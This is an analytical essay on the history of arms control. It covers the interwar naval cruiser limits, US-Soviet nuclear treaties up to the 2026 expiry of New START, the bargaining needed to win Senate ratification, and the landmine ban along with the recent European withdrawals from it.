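The cruiser race was smaller than the capital-ship race it replaced. The 31 unfinished or planned capital ships would have totaled nearly 1.1 million tons, assuming 35,000 tons each, though the three powers might not have completed them all. The 45 heavy cruisers allowed in 1930 could together displace at most 450,000 tons. Britain had 51 cruisers in 1928, down from 112 in 1914, according to Hansard (1928).

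### Admirals, treasuries and factions

Congress restrained the US Navy more than the treaty did. A House subcommittee cut $100 million from the 1923 budget and reduced the navy's personnel from 100,000 to 65,000. Four battleships broke down during manoeuvres in 1924. Congress authorised eight heavy cruisers that December but did not fund them at first. By February 1927 the United States had only two cruisers under construction, against 11 for the British Empire and six for Japan (Hansard, 1927).

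Winston Churchill, in charge of Britain's finances from 1924, argued that the country could not pay for both welfare reform and more cruisers, and he saw no threat from Japan that required them. The Admiralty wanted a build-up to balance Japan's rising power (Maurer, 2012). Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin expected Churchill to stay in the government if he lost the dispute, but thought the navy's ministers would resign if they lost. Baldwin sided with the navy, which accepted some delays in building destroyers and submarines.

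Japan's navy was divided over the treaty. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes growing opposition within the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, to the Navy Ministry's policy of accepting limits. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who had negotiated the treaty and then became prime minister, led the supporters of limits until he died in 1923. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, who was not a relative, led the opponents and wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength. The American fleet would be 67 per cent larger than Japan's at the treaty's ratio of 60 per cent, and 43 per cent larger at 70 per cent.

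### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined. The American delegates proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain, and later raised this to 400,000. Britain wanted at least 70 cruisers, or about 600,000 tons.

Britain had bases all over the world and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted 70 cruisers, many of them light ships with 6-inch guns, and a strict limit on heavy ones. The United States had few bases, so it wanted fewer, larger ships that could cross the Pacific. Even at only 7,500 tons each, 70 cruisers would total 525,000 tons, well above the American maximum for cruiser tonnage. Britain did not have 70 cruisers at the time, so the two sides were arguing largely about ships they might build later.

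Poor preparation made agreement even harder. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, opposed showing the British proposals to anyone in advance because Hughes had won so much credit with his surprise in 1921. The American delegate Admiral Hilary Jones had left earlier talks in London believing Britain accepted parity, and the British demand outraged him. Admirals dominated the sessions. In London, Churchill opposed parity in cruisers, and the Cabinet followed him. Coolidge told his delegates to state the American position firmly, regardless of who got the blame. The conference ended on 4 August without a treaty.

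Churchill had argued that failure to reach a naval agreement would do little harm, since the Americans would build slowly if Britain did. Britain did slow down, postponing two of the three cruisers planned for 1927 in November of that year (Hansard, 1927). But by February 1929 Congress had raised the American total of cruisers built, under construction or authorised to 33, including 23 heavy cruisers.

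### The Shearer affair

In 1929 the American public learned that shipbuilders had paid William Shearer, a self-proclaimed naval expert, to lobby at Geneva. In 1924 Shearer had gone to court to stop the navy from sinking the unfinished battleship *Washington* under the treaty. The newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst paid for the lawsuit, according to Time's *Army & Navy*.

Executives of two shipbuilding companies, Bethlehem and New York Shipbuilding, hired Shearer in March 1927. Orders had fallen sharply, and the industry calculated that limits on cruisers might cost it as much as $54 million. At Geneva, he posed as a journalist and gave reporters anti-British bulletins and tables of ships and guns, using a booklet the General Board had prepared.

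Shearer's arrangement with three shipbuilders came out when he sued them for $257,655 in unpaid fees. Time's *National Affairs* reported his statement that he had spent large sums to "break up" the conference. A Senate committee investigated, and the president of New York Shipbuilding testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. According to *Big Navies*, in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, he also testified that American shipbuilders had spent $143,000 lobbying for a merchant shipping law.

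Some people who had been at Geneva thought Shearer had done damage. The journalist Drew Pearson told the senators that he had been a real influence against Anglo-American goodwill, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). William Bridgeman, who had led the British navy ministry and its delegation, complained of "gross misrepresentation" in a letter reported in Papers Past's *Against Britain*. Shearer's own account is of little help, because he claimed credit when he wanted payment but told the Senate he did not claim to have broken up the conference (Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist*).

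Fanning concludes that Shearer made little real difference, and the course of the talks supports this. Shearer backed positions that the General Board had already chosen, and he had no say in the British Cabinet's refusal to compromise. French journalists, not Shearer, revealed the size of the British cruiser demand, the biggest leak of the conference. He may have had more effect on the cruiser bill that Congress passed in 1929. He supplied congressmen with statistics and later claimed that a secret British document he had obtained influenced the Senate. But Congress already had reason to build because of the failure at Geneva and a tentative Anglo-French deal in 1928 to restrict heavy cruisers but not light ones.

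### London, 1930

President Herbert Hoover and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald, who both took office in 1929, revived the talks and had their experts look for a "yardstick" that counted a cruiser's age and guns as well as its tonnage. Britain could then have more ships and the United States heavier ones, and both could claim equality. The values were a matter of judgement. Jones rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because it fired faster, and thought an old cruiser kept 60 per cent of its original value, while the General Board put it at 50 per cent.

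By September 1929 Britain had lowered its demand to 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, and the main remaining dispute was whether the United States could have 18 heavy cruisers or 21. Hoover called the General Board to the White House, but its members refused to give way. Cabinet officers followed them back to their rooms and argued until after eight in the evening. The Board accepted the British total but still insisted on 21 heavy cruisers. Hoover later approved 18. His secretary of state chose Admiral William Pratt, who favoured an agreement, as a senior adviser for the London conference.

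The London treaty changed building plans. Britain dropped three heavy cruisers, and the United States cut its programme from 23 to 18, with no more than 15 to be complete before 1936, according to Hansard (1930). Japan stayed at 12 instead of building more, as Papers Past reported at the time. The treaty text, reproduced by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy.

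Japan was allowed 69.75 per cent of American strength across cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only two-thirds as many heavy cruisers. Because the Americans would build theirs slowly, Japan would have 72.2 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935 and a declining percentage afterwards. Katō Kanji, by now chief of the naval staff, still objected. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi went to the emperor, who told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and Katō gave way. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty at home, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Katō's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

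### How the limits ended

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations. Its government now demanded the same upper limit for all three navies, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty let any one power end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, but not before 31 December 1936. Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936, and the Los Angeles Times predicted a naval race.

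The limits on battleships had held for nearly 15 years, but those on cruiser numbers had existed for only six. The treaties ended through lawful notice, not because one power caught another building in secret. The two years' warning gave the other powers a long time to respond to a rival's build-up before they lost their position.

### What the treaties were worth

Under the Washington treaty, the United States and Japan abandoned 19 capital ships they had already begun, against the advice of many of their admirals. This fits poorly with the sceptics' claim that rivals never give up weapons they want. But the navies wanted these ships more than the treasuries did. Borah had already tried to stop battleship building by cutting the budget, and Hughes doubted that the public would keep paying. Congress might have cancelled some of the American ships without a treaty, but it would have had no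 assurance that Japan would do the same.

Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that historians now generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending and improved relations. After the Second World War, however, the naval historian and rear admiral Samuel Eliot Morison argued that the treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless and that the US Navy would have been better prepared if the country had never signed one.

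Morison's point about the bases is well supported, because the treaty did forbid new fortifications there, though Fanning doubts that Americans would have paid to defend the Philippines. He is less convincing about ships. The United States did not build all that the treaties allowed, and in 1934 Congress had to approve more than a hundred ships to catch up. A bigger programme in the 1920s would also have produced mostly battleships of the type ordered in 1916, rather than the carriers and submarines that proved so important against Japan.

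How well each navy prepared depended largely on how it used the time the treaties bought. American officers, short of bases and money, redesigned their carriers and submarines for longer voyages. Japan's planners prepared for one decisive battle and later spent heavily on the *Yamato* class, the biggest battleships ever built, while neglecting defence against submarines. Britain relied too much on its battleships and its base at Singapore, and was defeated in South-East Asia in 1942. The delay therefore helped the United States more than its treaty partners, but it did not settle the quarrel with Japan over China and the Pacific.

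Bureaucratic politics affected every stage. Finance ministers and legislators who wanted savings pushed governments towards limits, and most senior naval officers resisted. Governments reached agreement in 1922 and 1930, when political leaders were willing to overrule their admirals, but not in 1927, when they were unwilling to do so. Shipbuilders wanted more orders but could not stop the London treaty. In Japan, the officers who lost the argument in 1930 controlled naval policy by 1934. The economic case for limits had also weakened by then, because governments had begun to see spending on warships as a way out of the Depression.

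## US and Soviet nuclear treaties, 1963 to 2026

From the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile silos from satellites, which made the silos easy to count. Warheads are small and easy to hide, and the first agreements did not limit them.

| Agreement | Main limit | In force | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Since 1963 | Underground tests |
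| SALT I Interim Agreement | No additional launchers for long-range missiles | 1972–1977 | Warheads per missile, bombers |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | 1972–2002 | Research, all offensive weapons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
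| New START | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | 2011–2026 | Stored warheads, short-range weapons |

### The test ban of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev towards a ban on nuclear tests. They could not agree on how to verify a complete ban. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so Kennedy wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would spy and offered three at most. The 1963 treaty therefore covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

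The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, supported the treaty on four conditions, which they called safeguards. The United States had to run an ambitious programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and get better at detecting Soviet tests. Kennedy accepted all four. The United States had carried out about 300 tests, or 17 a year, by the end of 1962, and about 730 more, or 24 a year, before it stopped in 1992. The treaty ended most of the fallout, and its parties have kept to it for more than 60 years, but it did little to slow the development of new weapons.

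### SALT I and the growth in warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in 1969. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the resulting agreements, known as SALT I, in Moscow in May 1972. One of these, the Interim Agreement, barred both countries from adding launchers for intercontinental and submarine-based missiles for five years, though they could modernise and make some replacements. This restricted the Soviet Union more, because the United States had stopped adding silos in 1967. The Soviet Union had added more than 200 a year in the late 1960s, although it had slowed by 1972.

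The agreement did not cover multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States had deployed MIRVs since 1970, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, report that Nixon's administration did not seek a ban on MIRVs, partly because the Joint Chiefs would not have supported it. These rounded figures, based on Pentagon estimates from the period, show what followed:

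| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| US long-range warheads, including bombers | 5,700 | 9,200 |
| Soviet missile launchers, built or under construction | 2,350 | 2,350 |
| Soviet long-range warheads, including bombers | 2,500 | 5,000 |

During a freeze on launchers, the American warhead total rose by about 60 per cent and the Soviet total doubled. The American lead in MIRVs did not last, because the Soviet Union began to deploy its own in the mid-1970s, and its land-based missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. Both sides had put their effort into what the agreement did not limit, as the naval powers did after 1922. The freeze may still have prevented a larger buildup,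 since more launchers could have carried more MIRVs.

### The ABM Treaty

Nixon and Brezhnev also agreed to limit missile defences. Supporters feared that a country with good defences might feel safe enough to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through them. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, shows that Washington had other reasons for wanting the treaty as well.

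Defense Secretary Melvin Laird believed American electronics would produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 he proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 sites. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the president and ran negotiations, opposed any deployment. In August the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie in favour. Laird concluded he would not get his 12 sites, so he began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. When senators later seemed willing to pay for more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, but the Soviet negotiators insisted on equality and got it.

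At first the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barely constrained the Pentagon, since Congress was unlikely to have paid for much more than the treaty allowed. Congress even voted to close the one American site, in North Dakota, soon after it began operating in 1975. The treaty became a bigger obstacle in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan wanted a much more ambitious defence, partly based in space. It let his scientists research such weapons but not test them.

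The Pentagon had also insisted on a clause that let either party leave the ABM Treaty if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The Soviet delegates and American supporters of a permanent limit thought the clause unnecessary. President George W. Bush invoked the clause in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Russia was complying at the time. The United States has since built 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty had allowed 100 at a single site but forbade a defence of the whole country.

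### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. The United States responded by placing Pershing II and cruise missiles in allied countries from 1983, despite mass protests. Reagan had already proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles. According to Perkovich, the Pentagon official Richard Perle had urged him to make the proposal when hawks needed to appear interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. In 1987 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unexpectedly accepted it.

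By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the United States had destroyed 846. Many were modern weapons that their armed forces had pushed to acquire, which is evidence against the claim that rivals give up only what they don't need. Each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, Americans could scan large containers as they left, because the permitted SS-25 missile resembled the banned SS-20. Scanning let the inspectors check for banned missiles without entering the workshops, which eased the transparency–security trade-off.

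Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as its terms required. US officials say Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. Washington made the accusation public in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The ban had held for about 20 years before the breach and remained law for another ten. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the treaty as unbalanced, which would explain but not excuse the cheating.

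### New START and what has replaced it

Treaties in 1991 and 2002 reduced long-range warheads. New START, which President Barack Obama signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, down from the 1,700 to 2,200 allowed by the 2002 treaty. But it counted a bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so Kreps and colleagues note that by some counts the 2002 cuts were deeper. Both countries also kept warheads in storage that they could put back on missiles, so either could quickly exceed the limit. The treaty's inspections and data exchanges were more valuable than its further cuts.

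New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 to pressure Washington over its aid to Ukraine but kept to the numerical limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. President Vladimir Putin later offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. "If it expires, it expires," President Donald Trump told the New York Times in January 2026, as Arms Control Today's *Trump on New START* (2026) reported.

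New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026) describes a confused last day that began with a press report that the two governments had agreed to act in good faith for six months while they discussed an update. Trump later announced that he wanted a "modernized" treaty instead of an extension. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Russia confirmed the discussions but US officials did not.

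Washington had two objections to keeping the old limits. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear rival "inappropriate" in a speech quoted by RFE/RL (2026). He also complained that New START left out short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. The first objection is about China. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has approximately 600 warheads and is producing more. That growth gives the United States a reason to want a different treaty eventually, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a one-year freeze with Russia, which would have left time to negotiate and done little harm if the talks failed.

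No treaty has replaced New START, and there is no sign of negotiations towards one. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, cited a source who said the two countries had no dialogue at all. The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva accepted that Washington was not yet talking openly of deploying more warheads, but claimed it was ready to bring back stored ones and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*).

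The closest thing to a successor is a political declaration. Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) notes that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same statement about nuclear war in 1985. Their governments were already negotiating over missiles then, and finished the INF Treaty two years later.

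### The price of ratification

A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president often has to win over people who distrust the other side. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former air force secretary, complained that the government was using SALT to push Congress into buying more weapons, when he had hoped for fewer. Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for the extra concessions that dovish presidents make to get a treaty approved. This is one form of ratification bargain, in which a government wins support for a treaty by granting weapons programmes or other concessions at home.

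| Agreement | President's party | Senate vote | What the president offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Democrat | 80–19 | The four safeguards |
| SALT I, 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | The Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and other spending |
| SALT II, 1979 | Democrat | No vote | Defence budget growth of about 4 per cent, up from 3 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Republican | 95–0 | Almost nothing |
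| New START, 2010 | Democrat | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation |

Kreps and colleagues explain the difference between the parties with a formal model. Each politician values a level of military effort *m*, as a share of the country's resources, at

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*)

Here *r* is the rival's effort. The first term is what remains for consumption, and the second is the country's share of whatever the rivals are competing for. A hawk cares more about that share and so has a high *g*. The best level of effort is then √(*gr*) − *r*. In an invented example where both countries spend 0.25, a senator with a *g* of 1 is content with that level, a hawk with a *g* of 1.44 wants to spend 0.35, and a dove with a *g* of 0.64 wants to spend 0.15.

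The dove in this example would cut spending even if the rival cut nothing. Senators therefore learn little from a dovish president's signature, because such a president might sign a treaty that the rival will break. A hawk's signature is more reassuring. The dove needs an endorsement from a respected expert in the Senate, who usually leans towards the hawks and can ask for a concession in return, normally more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can trust the endorsement even though they know about the bargain, because they can see what the president gave up, and the expert would demand much more to support a dangerous treaty.

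The three researchers then used archives, published accounts and interviews with officials to compare two pairs of treaties. The treaties in each pair had broadly similar terms, but a Republican signed one and a Democrat signed the other. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs and Laird made a late demand for new weapons, and Nixon agreed to Trident and the B-1. He gave up little, because he had already asked for more Trident money and, as Kissinger wrote, the government had been "determined to do" these things anyway. The navy eventually received 18 Trident submarines with 24 missiles each. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1, but Reagan revived it and the air force received 100.

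Carter satisfied the Joint Chiefs over SALT II but still lacked an endorser. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat respected on defence, asked for the military budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and Carter announced about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on a Senate vote on the treaty. Obama promised $80 billion when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010 and added about $4 billion after Republican gains in the midterm elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted most, opposed the treaty anyway, and the administration turned to Senator Bob Corker.

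These cases fit the theory well, but there are only four of them. Relations with Moscow were also worse in 1979, and more uncertain in 2010, than when the Republican presidents sought approval. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate real distrust of a treaty from a wish to deny the president a victory. It is unclear how much of the $85 billion was a premium, since Obama agreed that the arsenal needed some modernisation.

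The weapons outlast the limits, which matters for the value of the treaties. New START has ended, but the modernisation continues. The Minuteman III was designed to serve for ten years and has served for more than 50. The air force is replacing it with Sentinel, and *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) reports long delays and rising costs for the new missile. In October the air force was considering buying land for 120 new Sentinel silos, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026). The silos are part of a revised construction plan for the replacement, so they are not evidence of a larger force, but they do show that a Senate bargain can start programmes that run for decades.

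### The offices that negotiate

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 to argue for arms limits within the government without answering to the Pentagon or the State Department. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the SALT I delegation. Shortly after the Senate approved SALT I, Nixon's administration carried out what Kreps and colleagues call a "purge" of the agency's staff, partly to please hawks.

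Another ratification bargain ended the agency. In 1997 President Bill Clinton wanted a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the foreign relations committee, wanted to abolish several foreign policy agencies. Clinton announced a reorganisation just before the vote, and the State Department absorbed the arms control agency in April 1999. The department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005 and created a separate arms control bureau again in 2010. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio combined arms control and nonproliferation again, as part of a reorganisation in which the department dismissed more than 1,300 staff in a single day.

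The dates don't support blaming the lack of treaties on these changes, because the State Department negotiated New START in about a year, a decade after the agency had gone. But Washington did lose an independent voice in its internal debates in 1999. Smith had opposed missile defences when Laird wanted 12 sites. An assistant secretary who answers to Rubio can't easily oppose a policy that Rubio has announced. The loss of specialists may matter more if talks resume, because a treaty covering China, short-range weapons and stored warheads would need far more technical work than an extension of New START.

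### Do opposed aims make arms control impossible?

Trachtenberg (2025), who was a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, gives the strongest version of the sceptics' case in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the present world order and that Russia and China want to overturn it. In his view, their weapons serve that aim, so they will accept only limits that advance it. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when countries need it least. The United States could rely on Britain and France to keep a treaty, for example, but it has no need to limit their weapons.

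His main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped it would persuade the Soviet Union to build fewer offensive missiles, but the largest Soviet buildup of the missiles best suited to destroying American silos came after the treaty. He is right about the order of events, but the treaty did not limit offensive missiles, and between 1972 and 1979 the United States added about 3,500 long-range warheads while the Soviet Union added about 2,500. The negotiations also count against his theory. Laird wanted American superiority but accepted equal limits because Congress would not pay for anything better. Two governments with opposed aims can reach an agreement if each expects to gain from it or fears it would do worse without one.

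The INF Treaty is a harder case for Trachtenberg's argument. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors watch a missile factory. Trachtenberg mentions only the later Russian violation, but a ban that removed 2,692 missiles and held for about 20 years was surely meaningful. He could reply that Gorbachev had already abandoned the old Soviet aims, which may be true, but this makes his argument less useful as a guide to policy. Few people in 1981 expected Moscow ever to agree to eliminate these missiles. If outsiders can recognise that two countries' aims are compatible only after a treaty has succeeded, they cannot rule out a treaty in advance because those aims seem opposed.

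Total stockpiles give him more support. Perkovich puts the American stockpile at about 31,000 warheads at its height and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000, compared with roughly 4,000 each today. Treaties explain only part of this fall. The American stockpile had dropped to about 23,000 by 1987, before any treaty required reductions, and none of the treaties obliged either side to dismantle a warhead. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without inspections. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending, as Gray's saying would predict. Perkovich thinks that restraint and better relations encouraged each other. The INF Treaty fits this view, since it came before the fall of the Berlin Wall, but nobody can say how much it helped to improve relations.

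Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains the lack of talks differently. He argues that leaders negotiate when they feel the danger of having no agreement, and that nothing since the Cuban missile crisis has made that danger so vivid. They also fear that a rival will treat eagerness as weakness and demand concessions elsewhere, such as over Ukraine. This explanation fits the test ban better than Trachtenberg's does, because Soviet aims had not obviously changed between October 1962 and August 1963. It also fits 2026 better. Russia, which Trachtenberg describes as having no interest in mutual restraint, offered to keep the New START limits for another year, and the United States declined. Russia may have made the offer because the limits suited it, but that is an ordinary reason for signing an arms agreement.

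## The landmine ban and the states now leaving it

The naval and nuclear treaties were bargains among the strongest powers, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban in Ottawa without them. It lost no members until the winter of 2025–26, when five European countries that border Russia left.

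### From Geneva to Ottawa

Governments first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. Talks that ended in May 1996 produced only partial limits. For example, mines had to be detectable, and those outside fenced and guarded areas had to self-destruct, but states could take nine years to comply. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) blames this result on the states that used mines most.

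Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992 to seek a complete ban. The founders included Human Rights Watch, a Vietnam veterans' foundation and groups that cleared mines or treated the injured. They held conferences around the world and trained local groups to lobby their own governments. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997.

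Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, gave the campaign a way around the consensus rule. At the end of a conference of 50 states in October 1996, he invited governments to return within 14 months to sign a finished treaty. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let two-thirds of the states adopt a text if consensus failed. They never needed to vote, but the two-thirds rule meant that no state could expect to get its way by holding out.

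Members of the Ottawa treaty promise never to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. The treaty has no permanent inspection body. Members report on themselves each year, and researchers for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines compile public evidence in the annual Landmine Monitor, which is partly funded by governments. Most figures on the treaty's effects therefore come from an organisation that wants it to succeed, although many of those figures are unfavourable to the treaty.

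### The Joint Chiefs and Korea

In 1994, President Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed an immediate ban, mainly because of Korea. North Korea had about a million soldiers, and Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border. The Joint Chiefs argued that mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. They also wanted to keep the self-destructing antipersonnel mines that American forces scatter among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them.

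At Oslo, the American delegates asked for exceptions for both and for a delay before the ban took full effect. The other governments refused, and on 17 September 1997 Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support for the test ban in 1963 by promising them things the treaty did not cover. Clinton could not do the same, because his Joint Chiefs wanted exceptions to the ban itself, and the campaign's main demand was a ban without exceptions.

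In April 1996, 15 retired commanders disagreed with the Joint Chiefs and told Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. The case for mines was strongest for the first days of a war in Korea and much weaker elsewhere. President Barack Obama accepted that distinction in 2014 and gave up the use of these mines outside Korea. Donald Trump reversed the policy in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022.

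In November 2024 Biden broke with his own policy, which also barred transfers, by agreeing to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), this appeared to reverse an American moratorium on exports dating from October 1992.

### What the ban changed

These figures come from the Landmine Monitor's 2025 and 2026 editions:

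| | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Members' stockpiles | – | 94 countries have destroyed over 55 million mines |
| Outsiders' stockpiles | About 160 million in 1999 | Perhaps under 50 million |
| Producers | More than 50 countries at some time | 12, of which four appear active |
| Sales or gifts between states | Common before the mid-1990s | None proven from 1999 until the US transfers of 2024 |
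| Countries and areas with mined land | 99 in 1999 | 57 in 2024 |
| People killed or injured | About 6,400 a year on average, 1999–2024 | 6,929 in 2025 |

The decline in stockpiles held by states outside the treaty is the least reliable of these figures. The Monitor once estimated that China had 110 million mines, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than 5 million. That revision is almost as large as the whole decline, and nobody knows how many mines China destroyed. Russia still has about 26.5 million and the United States 3 million.

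The treaty also doesn't fully explain why the trade ended, since the American moratorium came five years before it. The decline in production is better evidence of its effect. Up to 40 countries have stopped making the mines, including four that never joined the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing them.

The 2025 casualty figure is above the annual average since 1999, based on the total of 165,724 that Common Dreams reports from the 2025 edition of Landmine Monitor. This looks like a failure of the treaty, but the totals include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which it does not cover. Improvised mines caused more casualties than any other device in 2024, and many of them came from armed groups, which cannot join the treaty. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of that year's 6,279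 casualties, three times as many as in 2020.

Countries outside the treaty also account for much of the harm. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar in 2025 and 1,602 in Syria, together half the world total. Many of the victims in Syria were people returning home after the civil war. We cannot tell from these figures how many people the ban has saved, but clearing a minefield removes a danger whatever happens to the treaty later. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

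Some of the 55 million destroyed mines were probably obsolete, and states outside the treaty scrap old mines too. But for Finland and Poland, the treaty removed a weapon that their armed forces had planned to use. Both joined only in 2012, after long worrying about how to defend their borders without mines. Each destroyed about a million, though Poland scrapped most of its stock after signing the treaty but before ratifying it.

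### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced two weeks later that it would leave too.

| | Joined | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Gave notice | Left |
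|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 81–1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 66–14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107–0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157–18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413–15 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These were the first withdrawals from the treaty to take effect, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* from the Mines Advisory Group, a founder of the campaign to ban landmines. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined at around the same time, and the treaty now has 162 members.

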